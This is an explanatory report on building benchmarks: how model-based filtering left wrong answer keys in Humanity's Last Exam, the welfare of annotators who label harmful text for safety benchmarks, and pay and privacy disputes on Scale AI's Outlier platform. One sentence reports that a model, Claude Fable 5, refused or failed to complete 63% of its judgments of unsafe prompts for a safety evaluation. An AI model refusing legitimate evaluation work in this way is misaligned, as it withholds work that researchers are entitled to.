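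The rules appear in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper that the two organisations and their contributors published in *Nature*. Each question had to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and impossible to answer by simple lookup. It had to be original or combine published information non-trivially, and it could draw on unpublished research. Contributors supplied a short answer or at least five choices, a detailed solution, and their name and institution. The organisers banned open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

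Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several leading models. The question went forward only if the models failed or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding more choices. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check.

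Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose questions to review in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, and contributors used the comments to improve it. About 6,000 candidates remained after this round. In the second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved the final selection. They kept some of these questions private to detect models that had learned the public answers.

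The reviewer instructions included in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. In that time, a reviewer can see whether a question is clear and has the right format, but can rarely check a graduate-level proof or a claim about a bird's tendons. The review was therefore much better suited to enforcing the rules on wording than to finding wrong answers.

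### Prizes and bonuses

Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes. The best 50 questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

The prizes average about $38 for each of the 13,000 questions that passed the model check. An expert paid $50 an hour, the MedFabric team's rate, would earn that in 46 minutes. A contributor who spent eight hours on a question and won $500 earned more, at $62.50 an hour, but at most 550 of the 13,000 questions won a prize. Writers received no cash for the rest, or for the roughly 57,000 attempts that failed the model check.

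HLE writers who spent extra time checking their answers did so unpaid, whereas Scale AI offers experts hourly pay through its Outlier platform. They might still have made the effort, since their names were on the questions and the organisers judged quality. But co-authorship required only one accepted question, and writers who wanted several chances at a prize had good reason to move on to the next question.

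GPQA, an earlier set of graduate-level science questions, paid writers a bonus when other experts in the field answered correctly, and another when skilled people from other fields answered incorrectly despite being able to search the web. A question with a wrong answer key could earn the second bonus but would usually lose the first. HLE's model check lacked this safeguard. It rewarded a writer when models gave a different answer from hers, even if hers was wrong.

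### How the model check concentrates errors

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions and 5% have a wrong answer key. Models will be marked wrong on nearly all of these, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. A model can match it only by making the same mistake as the writer, which is rare enough to ignore here. Suppose the models also fail 20% of the questions with correct keys.

| | Wrong key | Sound key | Total | Share with a wrong key |
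|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Failed by the models | 500 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 20.8% |

The check has created no new errors, but it has thrown out 7,600 sound questions and kept every faulty one. In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys before the check, *w* the share of those questions that models fail, and *s* the share of sound questions they fail:

share of wrong keys after the check = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*s*)

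The problem gets worse as models improve. If models fail only 10% of the sound questions, questions with wrong answer keys make up 34% of those that remain. If models fail only 5%, the share is just over half. A benchmark meant to stay hard for the best models therefore needs more careful checking with each new generation.

When every faulty question passes, the formula reduces to the original error rate divided by the overall pass rate. For HLE, 13,000 questions passed from 70,000 attempts, a rate of about 19%, so an original error rate of 5% would have become 27%. This is only a rough guide, because nobody knows the original rate and many attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

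Reviewers can bring the share of wrong keys back down, but they have to be accurate. To get back to 5% in the example, they would have to find 400 of the 500 wrong keys without rejecting any sound questions. Rejecting questions for poor style or low difficulty doesn't help unless those questions are also more likely to have wrong keys.

SimpleQA's model check had a milder form of the same bias, since only one of four responses had to be wrong. A second trainer then answered every question, which removed most of the wrong answer keys that had passed the check. HLE's reviewers had a much harder job and didn't have to solve the questions.

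### The audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed the errors when it tested its agents on HLE's biology and chemistry questions. It combined the agents' analysis with human review and concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

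The 29% doesn't apply to HLE as a whole, because biology, medicine and chemistry make up only 18% of it. Conflict with the literature is also weaker evidence of an error on HLE than on SimpleQA. HLE contributors could use their own unpublished findings, and a specialist may know that a published claim is out of date. But an outsider can't tell a question based on such knowledge from one whose writer was mistaken.

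In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues gave their own estimate of the rate of expert disagreement for the public set, 15.4%. Before the release, they had recruited students from leading US universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full, and had passed disputed answers between the students, the original writers and the organisers. They also reported a rate of about 18% from a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions after FutureHouse's audit.

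That review used several experts for each question. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. The organisers take this as a reason to use several reviewers and let writers respond. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, missed by the others, that settled a question in the writer's favour. The organisers also argue that some outside reviewers misunderstood multiple-choice questions that asked only for the most plausible option.

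These are good reasons to distrust a single objection. But even allowing for them, the rate is well above SimpleQA's 3%, and 18% of the questions remained in dispute after the experts had discussed them. The process may also have favored the writers, who could argue for their answers and stood to gain a prize or co-authorship, while nobody had a similar incentive to prove them wrong. The *Nature* paper describes HLE's answers as "easily verifiable", but an answer that needs an obscure paper to defend it is hard to describe that way, even if it is correct.

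The organisers responded to the criticism by announcing HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating. This lets them correct mistakes, but scores from different dates then come from slightly different tests.

### HLE-Verified

The most thorough revision so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. It accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and labelled the other 689 uncertain.

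Outside experts first judged each question, answer and solution separately. Several models also attempted the question eight times. Alibaba's experts made the final decision. When a question seemed fixable, two teams independently proposed corrections that kept its original purpose, and Alibaba's experts chose between them or combined them.

More than 668 questions may have had correct answers. "Uncertain" covers questions on which experts disagreed, or which needed specialist knowledge or sources that the team didn't have. Among the questions that weren't accepted at once, it was the most common judgment on answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others repaired a formula that had lost its formatting.

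One of the corrected computer science questions is about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The question was how much of the draft would be accepted if the two models were identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips perform the two models' calculations slightly differently, which produces tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, because the algorithm guarantees acceptance. An engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real hardware. The writer probably didn't notice that the question could be read as being about either theory or practice.

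Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only the text-only items whose question or answer changed.

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed, original | Changed, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
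| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For each of these models, the gain on the whole set was 26% to 29% of the gain on the changed questions. If scores on unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up roughly that share of the text-only set. That share is in the range expected from the selection effect, though some of the changes were too small to count as correcting a wrong key.

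The models also did better on the repaired questions than on the revised benchmark as a whole, which fits the same explanation. Sound questions got into HLE because they were hard, but a fairly easy question could get in if it was faulty, and the models can answer it once someone corrects the key.

The scores may also have risen because models helped to check the questions and suggested some of the repairs, which could have drawn the experts towards answers that models tend to give. This would raise the scores whether or not the new answers were better. Zhai and colleagues gave their experts the final say, but the experts could see the models' work. A group that solved a sample of the revised questions without seeing any model's answer could show how much this mattered.

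The five models in the table are in the same order before and after the revision, although the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek narrowed from 15.5 points to 11.8. The errors therefore mattered little for anyone using HLE to choose between models, but they made all of the models look further from expert level than they were.

The wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident. The *Nature* paper reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and presented this as a failure to recognise the limits of their abilities. But some of GPT-5.2's confident answers were correct and had been marked as mistakes because the key was wrong. On the changed questions, its calibration error (the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after the revision.

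### When the model corrects the expert

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems for *TheoPhysEval* from specialists in theoretical physics, who became co-authors. Each problem would typically take a world expert up to a day without AI. Contributors had to supply a solution that was easy to verify, hard to guess and impossible to look up. The organisers asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of but, unlike HLE's organisers, didn't reject those that AI could solve.

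Many of the answers were formulas, which people can write in several equivalent ways. To make grading easier, the team added specific values to the problems so that each answer became a number. For example, one contributor's question about how axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light became a request for two rates at stated masses and frequencies. SimpleQA's writers likewise made questions more specific when they replaced "where" with "which city".

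OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The team at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When the contributors looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected one each time.

Wrong keys are now easier to find in the HLE example because models are stronger. If 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and a model correctly answers 98% of the rest, it will disagree with the key on 69 questions. The key will be wrong in 50 of those, or 72%, compared with 21% in the earlier example. A disagreement with a model this strong is a good reason to recheck the expert's answer. At $3 a problem, requesters can also afford a model's independent second answer to questions that would take another specialist a day.

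A model can't entirely replace the second person. When it makes the same mistake as the expert, the answers match and nobody has a reason to look again. An expert who rechecks her work against the model's solution may also accept it too readily. This method suits physics problems with a definite numerical answer, since she can redo the calculation. Disagreements about a historical detail or a disputed result in biology would be harder to settle.

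Even these specialists sometimes wrote ambiguous problems. After the final tests, an automated analysis found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the team widened the answer key to account for this. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. None of the other models solved it either. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution depends on some play on the terms in the question, but they kept it because researchers also have to work with imprecise data.

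## Safety benchmarks: protecting people who write and label harmful text

FEVER and FEVEROUS had rules that kept out most distressing subjects, such as recent disasters and modern wars. The rules narrowed the datasets but didn't defeat their purpose, because claims about football results can still test a model's ability to find and weigh evidence. A safety benchmark must contain harmful requests, because it tests whether a model refuses them or whether a safeguard model, which screens a chatbot's input and output, recognises them. Somebody therefore has to write or read those requests.

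Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, distinguish harmful text that researchers seek, such as hate speech collected to train a detector, from harmful text they come across while working on something else. Banning topics protects annotators only from the second kind. Kirk and colleagues say harmful text can hurt the people who handle it, the people it describes and the researchers who publish on it. They propose HarmCheck, a standard for documenting how a project handled and presented such text.

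For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) asked writers for pairs of prompts on the same subject, one safe and one harmful. Their 15 categories of harm range from fraud and false information about elections to self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. A harmful prompt had to fit at least one category, so a writer could choose fraud and avoid the worst subjects, but people who edit or label others' text cannot choose its subject.

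### How harmful text affects the people who read it

The best evidence comes from content moderators, who review posts for online platforms and often see images and video as well as text. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Earlier surveys recruited moderators anonymously online, so nobody could tell how many had seen the invitation and ignored it.

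| | Earlier online surveys | One company, 80% response |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low well-being | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Distress was less common in the survey that most of the workforce answered, which suggests that troubled moderators were more likely to respond to the earlier surveys. But its respondents were also younger and had spent an average of 21 months in the job, compared with 52 months in an earlier survey, and either difference could explain the lower rate of distress.

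Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. For secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, the gaps were 8.7 and 8.9 points on a scale from 17 to 85. The two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points on each scale, although Spence and DeMarco call the pattern a dose–response effect.

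The survey can't establish that the content caused the distress. Moderators reported how often they saw material they found distressing, and someone who is already anxious may find more of it distressing. The survey also had no comparison group of similar workers in other jobs. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their well-being had improved since the move.

Clinical evidence is more limited. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) seen at a hospital in Barcelona. A single case can show that the disorder occurs among moderators, but not how often.

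Findings about moderators may not carry over to benchmark annotators, who mostly handle text and often work on a project for only days or weeks. But some annotation jobs are much closer to moderation. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data labeller, described annotating pornography for eight hours a day, then working a second job exchanging sexual messages with strangers. He said he developed insomnia and PTSD. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health services.

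*When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful output, have to use their own imagination to elicit the kind of material that moderators only review. The moderator surveys can't show whether this makes the work harder to bear or gives people a useful sense of control.

### Labelling toxic text for OpenAI

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Kenya, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The labels helped train a filter for ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers. Sama disputed much of what the workers said.

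| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2.00 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

A worker would have just over two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama wouldn't tell Perrigo which jobs paid close to $3.74. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

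The two accounts of counselling are partly compatible, because Sama described what workers were entitled to and the workers described what they could use. The workers blamed the shortage of sessions on pressure to produce more. Having a therapist available at any time helps little if seeing one makes a worker fall behind her target. Fairwork interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers for an assessment published in 2025 and found a similar problem. Wellness sessions were compulsory but could fall outside paid hours, until Sama changed its overtime policy in response. This supports the earlier workers' account only indirectly, since Sama had stopped moderating content in March 2023.

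OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also had to cover buildings, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that workers would have one-to-one counselling, a limit on explicit content and the right to refuse work without a penalty. Perrigo reports no attempt by OpenAI to check this. The FEVEROUS team similarly relied on its contractor's promises, but its annotators were reading Wikipedia rather than harmful text.

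Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Four workers said their managers attributed the cancellation to a critical TIME article about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

Junior labellers had earned a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Most of the team moved to other projects and lost the bonus, which was about 29% of the combined amount, and some people lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling managers that the labelling was "a way to provide for our families". Kenyans who had worked on ChatGPT later petitioned Parliament to investigate, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. They said the work had left them with PTSD and the pay was too low.

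### Three recent datasets

*SEA-SafeguardBench* hired 50 students at a leading university in Southeast Asia to write, translate and label prompts. The later *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate the training data for a safeguard model and hired 32 people to check a sample. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset in ten African languages and English, with three annotators and a coordinator for each African language.

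The table covers what the papers' ethics statements and descriptions of annotators report. A dash means that those passages don't mention the protection.

| | SEA-SafeguardBench | SEA-Guard | AfriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 50 students | 32 graduate students | 30, plus 10 coordinators |
| Pay | $18 an hour | $18 an hour | Above the average daily wage; no figure |
| Trial work | 10 items, paid even for those who failed | A test; payment not stated | Trial tasks; payment not stated |
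| Contract or signed consent | – | – | Both |
| Ethics approval | – | – | Yes |
| Warning | Asked to consider the data's sensitivity | Asked to consider the data's sensitivity | Told which kinds of harmful content to expect |
| Breaks | – | – | Optional, with extra time for tasks |
| Support | – | – | "Support channels" |
| Daily exposure limit | – | – | – |
| Right to withdraw | Yes | Yes | – |
| Pay after withdrawing | – | – | – |

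The two Southeast Asian projects give the clearest information about pay. Their annotators earned more per hour than OpenAI paid Sama to cover labour, management and offices, and at least nine times what the Kenyan workers said they took home. The researchers call $18 higher than usual but give no local wage for comparison.

AfriGuard offered more protection but disclosed less about pay. Azime and colleagues say in one place that pay exceeded the average daily wage in each country, and in another that it followed "international wage standards", without naming any. Annotators knew their rate because their contracts stated it, but the paper doesn't report it. Participation was voluntary, but the paper's account of consent doesn't specify whether annotators could leave partway through. Azime and colleagues also thank the annotators by name, which credits them for skilled work but publicly connects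 them with prompts about ethnic hatred and political manipulation in their own countries. The acknowledgements don't mention whether the annotators agreed to be named.

The number of people hired also affects how much harmful text each one reads. One part of SEA-SafeguardBench has the same 600 prompts and responses in every language, and 349 of the prompts are harmful. The team had 15 annotators for Thai but only three for Filipino. If each group divided the editing equally, each Thai annotator would have edited about 23 harmful prompts and each Filipino annotator about 116.

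AfriGuard's annotators probably read far more harmful text. Each language has about 2,000 prompts, half of them written to be unsafe, and all three of its annotators labelled every prompt. Each person read about 1,000 unsafe prompts, then went back through them to choose a category of harm. In languages where agreement was low, the team also asked annotators to review their labels.

Some of that reading was avoidable. After the reviews, all three annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label to 98.8% of the prompts on average. Once two annotators agree, a third can't change the majority. Showing the third annotator only the prompts on which the first two disagreed would have produced the same majority labels with almost a third less reading. The team would have lost its three-way agreement figures, but it could have estimated them from a small sample labeled by all three.

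### Warnings and consent

A warning protects people by letting those who are likely to suffer turn the job down. A personal history of trauma may be a good reason to do so. Spence and DeMarco cite a systematic review of legal professionals in which those with such a history were more likely to have secondary trauma. Someone with that history needs to know whether a job involves sexual violence or tax fraud, so AfriGuard's list of subjects is more useful than a general reminder that some samples may be sensitive.

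Consent is also weaker when people badly need the money, as the Sama workers did. Students with other income can refuse more easily, though the two Southeast Asian papers don't report how many refused.

### Exposure limits and rotation

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limiting annotators' daily exposure and spreading difficult tasks across a team. For *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, annotators received only 50 samples a day and had daily 15-minute well-being sessions. The paper reports no measurements of whether either step helped.

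Spence and DeMarco's survey gives some support for limits, but perhaps not for daily caps, since only people exposed every day differed noticeably from the rest. If the exposure caused the difference, whole days without harmful text could help more than a small amount every day. The survey didn't measure how much people saw in a day, so it can't show whether 50 items are safer than 250. A trial could test whether days off help by giving two groups the same weekly total, spread over five days for one and concentrated in two for the other.

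Rotation would provide such days, but with three annotators for a language, there may be nobody to rotate with. Adding annotators exposes more people to the material, and each new annotator has to learn the guidelines.

### Blurring and machine-written prompts

Blurring has the most direct experimental support of these measures. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) briefly reviews earlier research and reports that blurring and image filters reduced moderators' negative feelings without making them less efficient. In another experiment, moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and the experienced ones reported more stress.

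Blurring does little to protect people who label text, because they can't judge a sentence without reading it. Managers at Appen's Philippine centre acknowledged that even with images, workers sometimes have to remove the blur to decide. For text, the closest substitute is to have a model do some of the work. AfriGuard used the model Grok 3 to write its prompts, partly to reduce people's exposure to harmful text, though annotators still had to read them.

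SEA-Guard went further by using models to write and label about 870,000 samples per language. Its 32 annotators checked 100 samples each. They found that about 8% had both poor writing and unreliable labels, with most of the problems in Burmese. Errors matter less in a training set than in a benchmark's answer key, so people still need to check the test items.

Models may also refuse to judge harmful text. When Azime and colleagues tested automatic judges for chatbots' responses, Claude Fable 5 blocked or failed to complete 63% of its judgments on unsafe English prompts, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A team that wants to replace human readers with models therefore has to test which models will complete the judgments.

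### Counselling and resilience training

In the moderator survey, people who used their employer's well-being services had significantly lower secondary trauma than those who didn't, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or well-being. This comparison could understate the benefit of the services, since people who feel worse have more reason to seek help. About 61% of all respondents said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% said it improved their mental health.

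Worries about confidentiality were much more strongly linked to poor mental health than use of the services was. Distress can make people more suspicious, so the worry may be as much a result of poor mental health as a cause. Still, a requester could cheaply remove one reason for the worry by using counsellors who don't report to the annotators' managers.

Savio and colleagues followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, which employed all the researchers. The company offered regular sessions on coping skills during paid working time, and 80% to 90% of moderators attended. This contrasts sharply with the Sama workers' accounts and suggests that people will use support if it doesn't cost them money or put them behind on their targets.

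The results are less informative about whether the training works. Among the 131 moderators who answered all three surveys, average secondary traumatic stress went from 20.2 to 20.4 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, which was not a significant change. Burnout rose slightly, from 16.9 to 18.0, although the paper's abstract describes this as a decline. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how scores would have changed without the training. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk, which may have kept scores low from the start.

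Based on the published averages, the 180 moderators without a third survey had scored an average of about 22.3 for secondary traumatic stress in the second one, compared with 20.4 for those who stayed in the study. Some had joined too late to take a third survey, but others may have left because of the work. If so, the average stayed stable partly because moderators with higher scores had left.

### Opting out without losing pay

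Most of the evidence for a paid right to refuse comes from cases where workers lacked one. Sama's labellers lost their bonus when the explicit work ended, so anyone who asked to leave that work could have expected to lose it too. In the 2025 interviews, Sama workers told Fairwork that they stayed silent about problems because they feared their contracts would not be renewed. Between contracts, they could wait unpaid to hear whether Sama would rehire them. Workers in this position may not dare to refuse a task even if they are formally allowed to.

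Hourly pay protects annotators' income when they skip an upsetting prompt, but not when they leave the project. A SEA-SafeguardBench annotator who skipped a prompt would keep earning $18 an hour while she read the next, whereas a piece-rate worker would lose the fee. If she left the project, her pay would stop unless the requester paid for the remaining agreed hours or offered other work at the same rate. Neither of the Southeast Asian teams reports doing so.

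## Scale AI's Outlier: disputes over pay, status and personal data

Scale AI, which helped organise Humanity's Last Exam, also runs Outlier, an online platform where freelancers write prompts, rank chatbots' answers and correct their mistakes in fields such as coding, physics and mathematics. Their work is mostly used to train models, but it takes the same skills as writing and checking benchmark questions. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports more than 900,000 workers and lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the customers. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta has owned 49% of Scale since June 2025. AFP (2025) reported that other clients include Microsoft and the US Defense Department.

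Scale classifies these workers as independent contractors and pays them by the task. In the United States, contractors aren't covered by the minimum wage that the law guarantees employees, and several of the disputes about Outlier concern whether this classification is lawful. In Europe, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has challenged how much personal data Scale collects from the workers.

### Recruitment, tasks and lost access

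Outlier's website invites specialists to "Become the expert that AI learns from" and advertises flexible work for people with strong credentials, but the work can be very different from what an expert would expect. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) found that Scale had recruited people in fields such as medicine, physics and economics, and that workers' tasks included combing through Instagram accounts, collecting copyrighted work and transcribing the soundtracks of pornography. *Behind the Face of AI* (Clara and B, 2026), a comic by two anonymous trainers in France, describes their work as human chatbots for a large social media company.

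New contributors have to verify their identity and demonstrate their skills. Scale's privacy policy allows the company and its identity-checking provider, Persona, to collect selfies, images of government ID, and audio or video recordings at signup and periodically afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Workers in Portugal, the US, the UK, Argentina and Germany said in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that training and meetings are mostly unpaid.

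Scale uses a screen-monitoring tool on some projects, according to a notice from August 2026 summarised in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). The tool takes an image of the contributor's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale can suspend the account or withhold payment after an automated detection, and in severe cases a single image can be enough.

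At that rate, even a very accurate detector could cause problems for honest contributors. Someone who works 20 monitored hours a week produces 1,200 images a week, or 62,400 a year. If the detector wrongly flags one image in 100,000, that person has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm during the year. The harm from a false alarm depends on whether a person looks at the image before Scale acts on it.

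Kenyan workers have accused another Scale platform, Remotasks, of cutting them off without paying what it owed. The Data Labelers Association was considering legal action over accounts that were closed suddenly in March 2024. Scale told AFP that it had closed accounts for rule violations and had paid for all completed tasks. It also acknowledged reducing its presence in Kenya, which makes it harder to tell whether a worker lost an account for breaking the rules or because Scale no longer needed that worker.

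### What the work pays

A language specialist in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that her Outlier pay was roughly "the absolute bare minimum wage", though it varied between projects. Counting meetings, administration and training, she was sure it fell below the minimum. Another language worker in Portugal put the real rate at about $4 an hour, and one in the US put it at less than $5.

These are rough estimates from a few people, but two unpaid hours for every paid one would cut effective pay from $15 an hour to $5.

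In *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, Ciraolo (2026) describes a report that accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work and then underpaying them. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinationals, reports that workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale have also said they earned less than the legal minimum.

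Outsiders have trouble checking any of these accounts. AFP reported that non-disclosure agreements are common in the industry, and one former labeller it interviewed couldn't name her employer because she had signed one. Scale could settle much of the argument about pay by publishing the distribution of hourly earnings, counting time spent on training, meetings and rejected work.

### Contractors or employees?

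Scale defended the arrangement in a statement to SOMO, reported by Tech Policy Press, saying that contributors "choose when and how much they work". Workers at Appen's centre in the Philippines, by contrast, had fixed targets and a standard eight-hour day. But people who can choose their hours may still have no control over the pay for a task, which tasks they see or whether they keep their accounts.

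Two former workers sued Scale in California in December 2024 and January 2025, alleging that it had wrongly classified them as contractors and underpaid them. California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control how she works, that her work is outside its usual business, and that she has an independent trade. Flexible hours help Scale with the first condition, but the second looks harder to prove because Scale's business is supplying the data that contributors produce.

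The US Department of Labor separately investigated whether Scale was complying with federal pay law, but dropped the investigation in May 2025. That decision didn't establish that the contributors were genuine contractors, and workers could still bring their own cases under state law.

Surge AI, a competitor of Scale that supplies Anthropic with labelled data, has also faced legal action in the United States, according to AFP. A 2024 Intercept Brasil investigation, cited by SOMO, found that a platform used by Google required workers to waive their right to collective legal action. A worker who has lost a few hundred dollars in unpaid training is unlikely to hire a lawyer to sue alone.

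The best-known survey of US data workers comes from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, and TechEquity, which campaigns for better conditions in the technology industry. Both therefore have a position on the issue. They surveyed 160 people at various companies, not only Scale. People who were already in touch with a union or unhappy with their jobs may have been more likely to answer.

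| Survey response | Share |
|---|---|
| Regularly assigned tasks without adequate training | 87% |
| Believe they are training AI to replace other workers' jobs | 52% |
| Believe they are training AI to replace their own jobs | 36% |
| Have health insurance from their employer | 23% |

The figure for health insurance is low partly because companies don't usually insure their contractors. The figure for training is more surprising, and it matters to anyone who uses the data. Tech Policy Press reports that Brazilians who checked facts in posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen also lacked adequate training, though they had to judge claims about politics and devastating floods. By contrast, FEVEROUS's checkers had two graded rounds of practice before they labelled much simpler claims about Wikipedia pages.

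### Five complaints in four countries

On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. Two went to Austria's data protection authority, and one each went to the authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Companies with a main office in the EU normally deal with a single lead regulator. Scale has no such office, and Rijo explains that each worker could therefore complain to the authority where she lives and works. As a result, the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

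No regulator has ruled on the complaints. The table lists separately what noyb alleges, what EU law requires and how Scale has responded.

| Subject | noyb's allegation | EU rule | Scale's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Tools from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook collect data while people work | A website needs consent for trackers that aren't strictly necessary, and a legal basis for using the data | Scale discloses its practices, contributors consent to them, and it doesn't sell their data |
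| Identity checks | Persona repeatedly demands ID documents and video of workers' faces | A company can't use biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent | The checks prevent fraud, and contributors agree to them |
| Requests for data | Four workers asked for their personal data and got no answer | A company must normally answer within one month, or three if the request is complex | Scale rejects the complaints as a whole |

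### Trackers on the work pages

The most detailed evidence concerns the trackers, of which the complaints mention up to 19. The Dutch complaint includes a record of a worker's network traffic on May 22, 2026, showing connections to LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and several other services, according to EconoTimes. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a group that studies digital platform labour, found that a file of such data could be turned into a video of a whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

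DiPLab is also one of noyb's partners in the complaints, so regulators will want to repeat its tests. A network record can show that a browser contacted LinkedIn, but not, by itself, what LinkedIn did with the data or whether the worker had clicked on a consent notice beforehand.

Scale's policy supports part of the allegation. Popular AI reports that the policy, dated March 2026, describes sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. The main disagreement may be over whether Scale shares data from the pages where people work and whether those people validly agreed to it. Scale says it doesn't sell the data, but this doesn't resolve either point, because a company can share data with an advertising network without selling it.

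The trackers also need different justifications. Scale might need a record of activity to investigate fraud or fix a fault in the website, but it's much harder to see why an advertising network needs to know that someone is working on an Outlier task. Because contributors' work involves typing prompts and answers, a log of their keyboard input could contain customers' confidential material as well as the contributors' own data.

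### Face checks and the market in accounts

Scale has a plausible reason to check identities. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, including an advertisement that showed an Outlier dashboard. AFP reported that most labellers live in low-wage countries and that pay is much higher in Europe and the United States. This gives people elsewhere a reason to buy a European or American account. A customer who pays for a French physicist's judgment could then get the work of someone with no training in physics.

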